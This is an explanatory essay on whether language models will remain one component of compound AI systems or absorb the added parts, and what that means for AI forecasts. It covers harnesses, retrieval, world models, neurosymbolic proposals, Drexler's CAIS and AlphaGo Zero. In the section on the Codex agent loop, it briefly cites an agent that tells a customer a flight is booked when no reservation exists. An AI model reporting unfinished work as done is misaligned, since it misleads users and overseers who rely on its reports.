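# Language models as components of larger AI systems, and what this means for near-term forecasts

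## What does it mean for a language model to be one component of a larger system?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls it "a machine for continuing text". Developers adjust its parameters, usually many billions of numbers, until its predictions fit a very large body of text, and then train it further to follow instructions and work through problems. The model reads and produces text as tokens, which are integers that stand for words or pieces of words. It can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, a limit called the context window. In the notation of *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), a model is a learned function from a context $c$ to an output $y$. By itself, this function does not open files, run programs or keep a record of earlier calls.

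Commercial products combine language models with other software. A chatbot that answers questions about today's news needs a search engine, and a coding assistant needs a way to run the code it writes. Researchers call such an arrangement a compound AI system. Some expect language models to become one part among several, alongside search, solvers, memory or separately trained models of the physical world. Others expect single models to take over the work of those parts as the models improve. Which group is right affects which trends forecasters should extend and when they should expect AI reliable enough for regulated work such as medicine, finance and transport.

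### Where a model ends and a system begins

The term "compound AI system" comes from *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024), a post on the blog of Berkeley's AI research laboratory. The post defines it as a system that "tackles AI tasks using multiple interacting components", which may be repeated calls to a model, a retriever or an outside tool. This definition works well for a chatbot with a search engine attached, but less well for a large network, because every modern network also has parts inside it. The transformer, the design behind most language models, contains attention layers and feedforward layers that interact, but people don't usually call it a compound system for that reason.

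*AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes a single model from a compound system by whether one training process learned all the steps. A single model is one network whose parameters are learned together, however complicated its parts, and which does a task without other components doing part of it. If the data also passes through a step that this training process did not learn, such as a database lookup, a formatting rule or a second network trained separately, the whole is a compound system.

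Schiestle and Imbrie's main example is the mixture-of-experts design, in which a network contains several sub-networks, the experts, and a gate that activates only some of them for each input. After OpenAI released GPT-4, observers argued over whether it was one model or a system of eight. Schiestle and Imbrie think the answer depends on whether the gate was trained together with the experts, not on how many experts there are. If OpenAI trained them together, each output comes from one pass through one trained network, an eighth of which is active, and GPT-4 is a single model. If OpenAI instead trained eight models separately and added a gate to weight their outputs or pick one of them, GPT-4 is a compound system, though a user could hardly tell the difference. The rumours of eight experts and OpenAI's description of one model could therefore both be correct.

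Systems easily qualify as compound under the CSET test. Even prompt engineering is enough. If software rewrites a user's question to get a better answer, the rewriting counts as a second component because it wasn't learned in training. Almost any commercial chatbot therefore qualifies, so a forecaster who knows that a product is a compound system still knows very little about how much the extra parts contribute.

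Other definitions draw the line between model and system slightly differently. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory and technical documents. They define a model as trained parameters plus the architecture that applies them, which excludes prompts and retrieval databases. Like CSET, they treat a mixture of experts as one model. They differ from CSET on parts added to a finished network, though this matters little for forecasts. They count an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that a developer trains and attaches later, as part of the model because it does nothing alone. Schiestle and Imbrie treat a control vector, another late addition that pushes a network toward some behaviour, as a separate component.

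Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model becomes an AI system once it gains further components, such as a user interface. The European Commission classes AI agents as AI systems for the same reason. So a single model with a chat window is an "AI system" in EU law, even if the model does the whole task.

### The kinds of component

| Component | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's context | A web search behind a chatbot |
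| Tools and code execution | Carry out actions or exact calculations that the model requests | A Python interpreter |
| Repeated sampling | Calls the model many times on one task, then selects or combines the answers | AlphaCode 2, which writes up to a million programs for one problem |
| Checker | Accepts or rejects an output | A test suite, or the proof checker Lean |
| Symbolic solver | Derives consequences by explicit rules | The geometry engine in AlphaGeometry |
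| Memory | Keeps information between calls and sessions | Text notes or a database |
| Router | Sends each request to one of several models | Easy questions to a small, cheap model |
| Separately trained model | Does a job for which it had its own training | The network in AlphaGo that scores board positions |

Retrieval is the most common addition to a language model. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Software cuts the documents into chunks and turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that places passages of similar meaning close together. It also turns the user's question into a vector, picks the chunks whose vectors lie nearest, and puts them into the model's context along with the question. An operator can update the information the system uses by replacing a document, without changing the model's parameters.

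The benefit of repeated sampling depends on how well the system chooses among the samples. AlphaCode 2, Google's system for programming contests, tests the candidate programs by running them and discards those that fail. When no such test exists, a system can choose the most common answer. Agreement among samples is easy to measure, but the most common answer can be wrong because a model can make the same mistake repeatedly.

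A checker tests the language model's output, and checkers vary a great deal in quality. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* compares methods for grading an agent's work, which can also be used inside a running system. Checks written in ordinary code are fast, cheap to run and reproducible, but they can reject a valid answer that has an unexpected form. A second language model can judge open-ended work such as an essay, but its judgments vary from run to run, and developers need to calibrate them against those of human experts.

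A symbolic solver derives new conclusions, whereas a checker only evaluates answers produced by another component. In AlphaGeometry, which solves olympiad geometry problems, the language model suggests a construction to add to the figure, the symbolic engine works out what follows from it, and the cycle repeats. Systems that combine a neural network with explicit rules, logic or symbolic search are called neurosymbolic. A router resembles the gate in a mixture of experts, but the two fall into different categories under CSET's distinction because a router chooses among models that developers trained separately.

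### The harness, and what chooses the next step

A model does not run its own loop, so it is not an agent by itself, as *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out. The harness, which many engineers call a scaffold, supplies the loop. It is the software around a model that builds its context, runs its tool calls and decides when to stop. In *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues read the source code of eleven harnesses, most of them for coding. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, is about 100 lines of Python. It gives the model one tool, the command line, and limits the cost and number of steps. Anthropic's Claude Code has 43 tools, a permission system and support for sub-agents.

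In *What makes a harness a harness*, Macedo (2026) requires a harness to have a loop, tools, active management of the context, and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows instructions. A spending limit meets the last requirement, but an instruction in the prompt to be careful does not. Macedo distinguishes this kind of harness from an evaluation harness, which runs a finished agent on test tasks and records the score.

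Harnesses differ in what chooses the next step. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of steps in code, from agents, in which the model's output determines each step. A workflow for a long document might always write an outline, check it against set criteria and then write the text. An agent fixing a bug may need to change three files or thirty, so nobody can list the steps beforehand. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks where predictability matters, and warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound.

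Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Compound AI Systems Optimization*, offer a notation that covers both designs. They treat a compound system as a graph of operations. Operation $i$, which may be a model call, a search or a program, turns its input $X_i$ into an output

$$Y_i = f_i(X_i;\ \Theta_i),$$

where $\Theta_i$ stands for adjustable settings such as a model's weights or the wording of a prompt. A switch $c_{ij}(\tau)$ equals 1 when the output of operation $i$ goes on to operation $j$, given the state $\tau$ of the task so far. In a workflow, a programmer writes the rules for the switches. In an agent, the model's output sets most of them.

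The boundary of a training run affects how developers can tune a system. They train a single network by passing an error signal backwards through all its layers, which requires every layer to be differentiable, meaning that a small change in its parameters must produce a calculable change in its output. A search engine or a code interpreter is not differentiable, so the signal stops there, and developers have to tune the parts of a compound system by other means.

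### One request from start to finish

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a user's request, such as adding an architecture diagram to a project's README file.

1. The harness assembles a prompt. Ahead of the user's sentence it places general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, and the name of the current folder.
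2. It sends the prompt to the model. The reply contains some reasoning and a request to run a command that prints the README file.
3. The harness runs the command and appends the contents of the file to the prompt.
4. It sends the longer prompt back to the model. The next reply may request an edit, which the harness carries out and records in the same way. This step can repeat hundreds of times.
5. Eventually the model returns an ordinary message with no tool request, for instance that the diagram is now in place. The harness shows the message to the user and stops.

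Codex resends the whole history with every call to the model, because the model retains nothing between calls. When the history grows too long for the context window, the harness replaces it with a shorter version.

The loop stops because the model outputs a message that the work is finished, which is weak evidence that it is. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends by telling a customer that a flight is booked, when what matters is whether the reservation exists in the database. With a checker, before stopping, the harness would look up the reservation or run the project's tests and send any failure back to the model.

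### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who describes language models as "just one component" may be making any of three claims, and they have different consequences for a forecast.

Many products already combine language models with other software. In 2024, Zaharia and colleagues reported that, by a count at the software company Databricks, 60% of applications built on language models used some form of retrieval and 30% used chains of several steps. All the coding agents that Barbaste and colleagues examined are compound systems.

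A test of an agent measures the model together with its harness, the software around it, so a trend in agents' scores already includes whatever the harness adds. The fact that a model is one component of a larger system is therefore no reason on its own to move a forecast earlier or later, but it does affect how to read the scores. When Google launched Gemini, it reported 90.04% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, against 86.4% for GPT-4. Google's figure came from a procedure that sampled 32 answers per question. With the simpler prompting used for the GPT-4 figure, Gemini scored 83.7%, below GPT-4. A forecaster who attributes such a score to the model alone will misjudge what the next model is likely to add and overlook the gains still available from better software around the current one.

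The essential-parts claim is that components other than language models will do a necessary share of the thinking. AlphaGeometry fits this claim because its symbolic engine carries out the deductions. Most ordinary agents do not fit it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a harness that handles execution, memory and routing, while the language model does all the reasoning. Such a product is a compound system, but it does not support the essential-parts claim. Checkers are harder to place, because a test suite contributes no ideas but may still keep wrong answers from reaching the user. A practical test is whether a better model would make up for the loss if the component were removed. If training can build the component's function into the model, a process called absorption, the component was useful for a time but not essential.

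If the essential-parts claim is right, better language models are not enough, and the necessary component that develops most slowly limits progress in each field. Forecasts should then differ by field, because mathematics has proof checkers and software has test suites, but no program can accept or reject a business strategy as reliably. A missing component delays progress in a field. But deterministic components, ordinary software that gives the same output for the same input, could make a system dependable sooner than the model alone would be, because engineers can test them thoroughly or even prove them correct.

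The replacement claim is that some other kind of AI will take over the central role, perhaps a network trained mainly to predict how physical environments change. The spread of compound systems doesn't imply this. Most of Zaharia and colleagues' examples are built around a language model, and a language model that learns to do the work of its tools is still a language model. If replacement did happen, trends in the performance and cost of language models would stop being useful for forecasting at some unknown date. A forecaster would have to allow for the possibilities that the successor may take a long time to invent and that it could then improve faster than language models have. These possibilities justify widening the range of forecast dates in both directions, but give no obvious reason to shift its middle.

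## Why do some researchers expect language models to be only one part?

Some engineers who build products expect language models to be only one part because they find that extra software often improves a product more cheaply than a better model would. Other researchers think language models lack particular abilities, such as learning from experience or predicting physical events, and a few think the whole approach cannot reach human-level intelligence. The engineers' argument is about how best to use the models available at the time, so it could be right even if language models turn out to have no lasting gaps in ability.

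### The engineering case

Zaharia and colleagues argued in 2024 that compound systems would remain the best way to get quality and reliability from AI even as models improved. Their reasons concern cost, control, data and the return on effort.

"The Shift from Models to Compound AI Systems" gives the example of a model that solves 30% of programming-contest problems. Tripling its training budget might raise this to 35%, whereas software that samples many programs from the same model and tests each one might raise it to 80%. These numbers are hypothetical, but AlphaCode 2, which works this way, matched the 85th percentile of human contestants. For medical exams, Microsoft's Medprompt searched a database for similar solved questions, had GPT-4 write out reasoning for each, and then sampled and judged up to 11 answers. Microsoft reported a 9% gain in accuracy over GPT-4 with ordinary prompting.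 Developers can also test a software change much faster than they can complete a training run.

Language models have since improved at contest programming far more than the example assumes, so its comparison of 35% with 80% is out of date. The reasoning still applies to any task where a model finds the answer in some attempts but not most, and software can check which attempts succeeded. A later model may succeed at the first attempt, though, in which case the software adds nothing on that task. The argument therefore explains why so many products are compound systems, but doesn't show that they must stay that way.

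The argument from data is more likely to hold as models improve, because it rests on two problems that greater capability would not solve. First, training ends on some date, and a model cannot take in later facts unless another component supplies them. Better reasoning would not reveal the result of yesterday's blood test, for example. Second, a company may want its assistant to answer each employee only from files that the employee has permission to read. A model trained on all the files has no dependable way to withhold some of them from some users, while a retriever can check permissions before it puts a file into the context. In both cases, however, the added component just supplies information. The language model may still do all the thinking, so the argument only partly supports the essential-parts claim.

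Zaharia and colleagues give control as one reason, because they consider it nearly impossible to guarantee that a neural network will avoid a given behaviour. A developer can instead filter the outputs, or use retrieval to attach citations and verify facts. Better training can make bad outputs rarer without guaranteeing that they never occur, so this reason still applies as models improve. How much such controls help depends on whether a programmer can state the rule exactly. Ordinary code can reliably stop a payment above a set limit, but nobody can write a rule that picks out all bad medical advice. Zaharia and colleagues also warn that adding a content filter to a chatbot can create new security risks. Even so, the need for control supports the essential-parts claim more directly than their other reasons do, at least where a customer or regulator demands a guarantee.

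They also argue that each model offers one level of quality at one price, while applications differ in what they need and can spend. Code suggestions that appear as a programmer types need a small, cheap model. A client might pay a few dollars for a correct legal opinion, but a single call to GPT-4 could use only a few cents of that. FrugalGPT, a router, learned from a small set of examples where to send each request. It matched the best single service at up to 90% lower cost, or beat it by up to 4% at the same cost.

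This argument is now weaker for expensive requests. Developers now train reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer and can use far more computation on a hard question than on an easy one. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) reports that this raises the computing cost per query by orders of magnitude. A client with a few dollars to spend can therefore get more work from a single model than before. Sending easy requests to a small model still saves money.

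### Abilities that may need something new

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that he was sure large foundation models will be the key component of any artificial general intelligence (AGI). Foundation models are broadly trained networks that include today's language models, and Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of humans. He thinks the only debate is whether these models are "a key component or the only component". When pressed, he leaned towards the view that AGI will also need one or two more big innovations.

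Hassabis said that today's models do not learn continually. A chatbot can look something up, but its parameters stay the same afterwards. He said models also need better planning over long periods and better memory, which he thinks should keep what is important instead of storing everything. In *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, Kahn (2026) reports that Hassabis also listed the ability to learn from just a few examples among the things current models lack.

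Hassabis proposes world models as the route to long-term planning. A robot with a good world model could compare many courses of action before moving. He sees Veo, Google's video generator, as a beginning. He reasons that a system that produces realistic clips of liquids and solid objects must have captured something about how they behave, though not with a physicist's accuracy.

These gaps do not by themselves support the essential-parts claim, because a missing ability does not imply a missing component. If Google found a training method that let Gemini learn continually, Gemini would still be a single model. Hassabis's plans are mixed evidence for the claim. He is interested in hybrid systems and cites AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores many possible continuations of a game and spends most effort on the promising ones. He also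 mentions AlphaEvolve, which combines language models with evolutionary methods to look for new knowledge. But Google also intends to bring text, images and video together in one model.

Some of these gaps have closed more than others. In January 2026 Hassabis said that nobody had cracked continual learning, and described Google's new Personal Intelligence feature as baby steps towards it. He wanted a method that changes the model itself over time, which goes deeper than putting a user's data in the context window. Coding agents also still rely on the context window. Planning has advanced further, and these agents can now take hundreds of steps towards a goal. But Hassabis's standard is a person who spends four years on a degree to get a better job in ten years.

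Hassabis's standard for creativity is also higher than usual. AI systems have now proved conjectures that were open for decades, which removes most doubts about whether they can construct long mathematical arguments. Hassabis had said in advance that solving such problems would not be enough. He wants a system that can come up with an important conjecture, or a theory comparable to general relativity.

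### LeCun's objection to language models

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, holds a much stronger view, the closest of any researcher discussed here to the claim that language models will be replaced. He believes they are useful but will never reach human-level intelligence, which is why he left Meta in late 2025 after 12 years running its AI research.

Kahn reports that at Davos in January 2026, LeCun explained the success of language models by saying that "language is easy". Text consists of a limited set of symbols in sequence, whereas a camera produces continuous, noisy data, much of it unpredictable. In July, he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). LeCun has also argued that small errors compound as a language model writes one token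 after another. But his central argument is that people can plan because they can predict what their actions will do, and he cannot imagine a working agent without that ability.

In 1943, before AI was a field, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind carries a small model of external reality and uses it to try out alternatives before acting. 蒋 (2026) recounts this history in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, a Chinese-language survey of the field, and describes a 2024 experiment that supports LeCun's worry. Researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi trips. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to allow for detours, which suggests that it had learned descriptions of trips without forming a usable map of the city. The result doesn't show that every language model has this fault, because the researchers trained this one on directions,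 while leading models now also train on images and video.

LeCun's claim about agents has not held up well in software, where Codex and similar agents complete long tasks without a separately trained world model. The language model may already predict the effects of its commands well enough, or it may rarely need to, because an agent can run a command, read the output and undo a mistake. Trial and error is much riskier when a robot is carrying glassware or a controller is running a chemical plant, so success at coding is weak evidence about whether those systems need an explicit predictor.

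### How a system plans with a world model

In 2022, LeCun proposed an alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a compressed description of the scene rather than every pixel of the next image. The description can leave out details that are unpredictable and irrelevant. For example, when a robot arm sets down a glass of water, no model can predict the exact pattern of ripples, and the pattern does not matter for the robot's next move.

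Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, with LeCun as a co-author, built a small and complete example. It has two trained parts. An encoder turns the image at time $t$, written $o_t$, into a vector $z_t$ of 192 numbers. A predictor takes that vector and an action $a_t$, such as a movement of the arm, and outputs a guess at the next vector:

$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t), \qquad \hat{z}_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t).$$

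Maes and colleagues train both parts together on recordings of images and actions. The recordings include no rewards and no description of a task. Training reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{SIGReg}(Z),$$

where the first term is the error of the prediction. With that term alone, the encoder could give every image the same vector, which would make prediction perfect and the vectors useless. Researchers call this failure collapse. The second term, SIGReg, prevents it by pushing the whole collection of vectors $Z$ towards a Gaussian distribution, a cloud spread evenly in all directions. To measure the fit, the software projects the cloud onto 1,024 random lines and tests whether the points on each line follow a bell curve. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term.

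After training, the parameters stay fixed and the system plans by search:

1. The encoder turns the current image and an image of the goal into vectors. The goal vector is $z_g$.
2. The software generates many random sequences of $H$ actions.
3. For each sequence, the predictor works out the resulting vectors one step at a time, up to the last one, $\hat{z}_H$.
4. The software scores each sequence by its cost, the squared distance $\lVert \hat{z}_H - z_g \rVert^2$ between the predicted end and the goal. It then generates new sequences similar to the best ones and repeats the process.
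5. The system carries out only the first few actions of the winning sequence, takes a new image and plans again.

This system chooses its next action by comparing predicted consequences, whereas a language model agent outputs its next action directly. In principle, a developer could add a safety rule to the search that rejects any sequence of actions predicted to bring the arm near a person. The rule would be only as reliable as the predictor, because it would apply to predicted consequences rather than real ones. The whole system is a compound system by CSET's test, because the training process that produced the encoder and the predictor did not produce the search.

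Maes and colleagues' model has about 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. They tested it on four simulated tasks. Its success rate at pushing a block into a target position was 18% higher than that of PLDM, an earlier JEPA also trained from raw pixels. It planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, which uses an existing image encoder trained on about 124 million pictures. DINO-WM did slightly better at moving a cube with a robot arm in three dimensions, and both PLDM and DINO-WM did better on the simplest task, moving between two rooms.

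Maes and colleagues also tested whether their model had learned any physics. When an object in a recording suddenly jumped to another place, the prediction error rose sharply in all three environments. A sudden change of colour produced a smaller rise that was not statistically significant. The model had evidently learned that objects don't jump from place to place, but that is much less than it would need to understand a kitchen or a hospital ward.

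The system still plans only over short horizons, partly because the predictor's errors accumulate from step to step. LeCun's criticism of language models therefore also applies to his own design, although frequent replanning limits the effect of these errors. Later work in 2026 has tried to extend the method. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) applies it to driving and points to experiments with hierarchical planning, in which a system plans in large stages before it fills in the details. *LeWAM* (2026) reports planning towards goals 100 steps away. It trains one network both to predict the next state and to propose actions, which were separate jobs in earlier designs. The network can act immediately or use its predictions to choose among its proposals. Even if world models replace language models, they too may develop towards single models.

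### AMI Labs and the contest over world models

LeCun founded AMI Labs, short for Advanced Machine Intelligence, to pursue this programme. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported that the Paris company, then less than three months old, had raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion. AMI Labs aims to build world models that predict in compressed form, as JEPAs do, and that let systems plan "subject to safety guardrails". Its target fields include industrial process control, robotics and health care, where a wrong action can do serious harm.

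The company's first partner is Nabla, which makes software that writes notes on doctors' conversations with patients. Nabla will get early access to AMI's models and hopes to use them in health systems that the FDA could certify (Fortune, 2025). No such system has appeared yet. In September 2026, AMI's head of world models, Michael Rabbat, said that the company was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing product plans (ClawBeat, *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets*, 2026). *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs*, an encyclopedia article, puts a saleable product around five years away. Although the replacement claim has a great deal of money behind it, forecasters do not yet have a product whose progress they could track.

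Researchers also disagree about what a world model is. LeCun means a model that lets an agent predict the consequences of its own actions. ABC News' *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (2026) reports that Fei-Fei Li, whose company World Labs generates three-dimensional scenes, means a model that learns "the statistical structure of space and time", including how a garden looks from a new angle. 蒋 reports that Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that anyone has settled what a world model should represent, or whether an internal picture of physical reality would produce general intelligence.

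The disagreement that matters most for forecasts is between Google's approach and LeCun's, and results on pushing simulated blocks cannot settle it. Veo learns by generating video, while LeCun's company argues that generative methods work badly on real-world sensor data because so much of it is unpredictable. If Google is right, a model like Gemini could learn enough physics from ordinary training on video to make a separate world model unnecessary. If LeCun is right, the best physical predictor will come from a different kind of training, and its developers will have to connect it to a language model or do without one.

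### Marcus and the case for symbols

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes the essential-parts claim in its clearest form. He proposes remedying deep learning's weaknesses with neurosymbolic systems, which join neural networks to symbolic techniques. In a 2018 appraisal, as Belova and colleagues summarise it, Marcus granted that deep learning was very good at perceptual classification but argued that it had no natural way to represent hierarchical structure, cause and effect, or variables like those in algebra. Variables matter because they let a rule cover unseen cases. For example, the rule $x + 0 = x$ holds for every number, but a network that has learned addition from examples may fail on numbers much longer than any in its training.

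This argument goes back at least to 1988, when Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that a mind's design must guarantee that it can recombine familiar parts by rule, and that the neural networks of the time did not guarantee this. But the symbols in purely symbolic AI had no connection to the world, and its programs broke down in messy surroundings. Marcus and others therefore want to combine neural networks with symbolic AI.

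The evidence seemed to favour these researchers in July 2024, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by combining language models with formal proof. Since then, general-purpose language models have passed that standard with proofs written in ordinary language. If Marcus's argument predicts that networks cannot carry out long chains of abstract reasoning without a symbolic engine, these results refute it. Fodor and Pylyshyn's point about guarantees still stands. A network that nearly always applies a rule correctly is still different from a program that is guaranteed to, and the difference matters most where a single failure would do great harm.

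Belova and colleagues have updated the argument. They think language models reason deeply only in fields that already have rigorous abstractions, such as mathematics and coding. For other fields, they would first build explicit abstractions, such as knowledge graphs, which record facts as links between named things. They would then train small specialist models on lessons generated from these abstractions. A front-end model would divide each question among the specialists.

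Automatic feedback could also explain their observation. In mathematics and coding, software can mark an answer right or wrong, so developers can train a model on huge numbers of problems. If feedback is what matters, medicine needs better ways to score answers more than it needs a knowledge graph. In addition, much of the symbolic work in Belova and colleagues' plan takes place during training, so a specialist that has learned the rules might no longer need them as a separate component.

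### Two earlier forecasts

In 2019, before most people had heard of language models, Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* predicted that AI would develop as a large collection of systems that each do a limited job, such as translation or planning. He called this comprehensive AI services. The collection as a whole would have general intelligence. It would include services for developing new services, and agents would be one of its many products. Drexler also separated doing a task from learning how to do it, so a competent system would not need to improve itself. He considered a collection of services safer than a single powerful agent, because people can inspect what passes between services more easily than what happens inside the agent.

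The economist Robin Hanson asked in *How Lumpy AI Services?* how far tasks can be divided. He called a set of tasks a "lump" if splitting it among separate services would be much less efficient. He compared this with a firm's choice between making something and buying it. Firms tend to keep work in-house when it needs close coordination with their main decisions and is hard to specify in a contract, and they buy the rest. Few economists expect this to produce one enormous firm, and Hanson likewise expected large AI systems to keep a lot of internal structure.

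Drexler's critics expected larger, more unified systems. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that structured systems would come first because they need less computing power. But he thought a single trained agent would do better at most tasks once someone could build one. Another critic pointed out that if many services need similar abilities, combining the services may be more efficient.

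The critics have been closer to right on this question so far. One language model now translates, summarises, writes code and answers medical questions, tasks that Drexler had assigned to separate systems. When he revisited the report in 2023, he acknowledged that he had imagined specialised systems and that a single general technology could provide many services. He thought this weakened his case but did not defeat it, and he still expected leading applications to use several models. He was right that a system can be competent without learning as it works, since the parameters of today's products do not change during use.

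Hanson's comparison with firms fits the present pattern quite well. The abilities that draw on language and general knowledge have ended up together in one very large component. Search engines, databases and permission systems remain separate, and they have clearly specified inputs and outputs, like the goods that a firm can easily buy under contract. An agent can also divide its work. Claude Code can pass parts of a task to sub-agents, but these are general language models with different instructions, not the narrow specialists that Drexler forecast.

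Seth Herd's forecast, *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (2023), made the language model the central component from the start. Herd had spent about 20 years studying how the brain produces executive function, the ability to direct one's own thinking. At the time, programs such as AutoGPT had begun to call GPT-4 repeatedly to pursue a goal. Herd saw them as early cognitive architectures, systems that combine separate mental capacities as the brain does. The language model would supply fast, automatic responses. Software would add executive function by setting subgoals, checking results and abandoning failed plans. It would also add episodic memory, a searchable store of past events.

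Herd expected these additions to strengthen one another. If a system failed to order a hairbrush from a website, its executive function could identify the difficult step, and its memory could then find a record of an order from a similar site. Because such software is cheap to write, individuals and small firms could contribute, which Herd thought would speed up progress towards general AI. Herd also accepted that larger models might overtake the whole approach.

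The forecast was right about the form agents would take. Harnesses with tools, memory and sub-agents are now standard for coding. AutoGPT often got stuck in loops, whereas current agents can work productively through hundreds of steps. But Herd also supported the claim that other parts are essential by arguing that language models alone had little or no executive function, so they could not stop to think about a hard decision or consider it in several ways before answering. Reasoning models no longer have that limit. They learned in training to break a problem into parts, find errors in their own work and try other methods. A minimal harness such as Mini-SWE-Agent leaves nearly all of this to the model. Memory has changed less, and agents still keep it outside the model.

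## Why do others expect single models to absorb the added parts?

Reasoning models took over work that Herd had assigned to outside software, and some researchers expect models to absorb most other added parts too. An engineer builds a component to make up for something a model does badly. The component shows what good performance looks like, and a later training run teaches the model to do the job without help. Schiestle and Imbrie call this system-to-model innovation.

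### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In chess, many researchers tried to build in human understanding of the game, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed methods for finding edges and shapes.

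Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computation. A researcher with a fixed amount of computation can improve a program only by adding human knowledge, which always helps at first. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the program with built-in knowledge.

Schiestle and Imbrie point out that Sutton's claim is about general methods, which somebody has to invent before anyone can scale them. Many readers nonetheless take the claim to mean that scale is enough. Getting from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, however, took new training methods as well as more computing power. Without fine-tuning, for example, the model could get stuck repeating itself.

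Sutton's essay also doesn't predict that every system will become a single network. It names two methods that seem to scale without limit, learning and search, and search is often a separate component. The lesson counts against components that contain people's ideas about how to think, such as a fixed sequence of reasoning steps or a hand-built set of concepts. It gives no reason to expect systems to stop using tree search or software that samples many programs and tests them. It also doesn't apply to a database of today's prices, which contains no ideas about how to think. Sutton's examples all come from fields where researchers could easily score success, so the lesson is less certain in fields where they can't.

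### Barnett's reply to Drexler

Matthew Barnett added an argument about cost in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 reply to the report on comprehensive AI services. Barnett thought Drexler had neglected foundation models. Training a new model for each task might make sense when training is cheap, as it mostly was in 2018, but it is extremely wasteful when training a model to perform adequately takes about $10^{25}$ operations, because a general model's knowledge can transfer to almost any task.

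Barnett illustrated this with invented prices. In the example, automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Alternatively, a developer could spend $999 billion on a general model and then $1 billion to adapt it to each task. The first task costs the same either way, but ten tasks cost $10 trillion with separate models and about $1.01 trillion with the shared one. Barnett concluded that many tasks would become cheap to automate soon after the general model existed, so automation could arrive in one big lump, the opposite of what Hanson had predicted.

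Barnett still expected some specialisation, since a general model costs more to run than a small one. A company might compress an adapted copy for translation, but would want a fully general system to do a chief executive's job. One commenter objected that AI could have developed as a set of modular services but had instead produced three big labs with three big models. Barnett answered that human assistants are also highly general, yet people still divide their labour.

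The cost argument is strongest for abilities that need expensive training and draw on the same knowledge. A proof checker or a permission system needs no training run, so merging it into the model would save nothing. If a company adapted several copies of one model separately and had them work together, they would still form a compound system by CSET's test. Barnett's argument therefore makes it likely that most AI systems will share a common origin, but not that a single model will do each job.

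### From two networks to one in AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's Go programs offer the best measurements of what absorption can do. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had one network to propose moves and another to estimate who was winning. Monte Carlo tree search used both to look ahead, helped by rollouts, which are fast simulated games played to the end. AlphaGo Zero replaced the two networks with one. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, write it as

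$$(p, v) = f_\theta(s),$$

where $s$ is the board position with its history, $p$ is a list of probabilities for the possible moves, $v$ is an estimate of the current player's prospects, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters.

The program learned by playing itself. Before each move it ran 1,600 simulations in the search tree, guided by the network, and these produced a better list of move probabilities, $\pi$. At the end of the game it recorded the result $z$ as $+1$ for a win and $-1$ for a loss. Training then reduced the loss

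$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term improves the network's prediction of the winner. The second pulls its immediate guess at a move towards the move the search preferred. The third keeps the parameters small so that the network doesn't just memorise games.

Through the second term, the network learns to guess immediately what the search found by looking ahead, so it absorbs some of the search. But a search that begins with better guesses also finds better moves, so DeepMind recombined the updated network with the search and repeated the process (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017).

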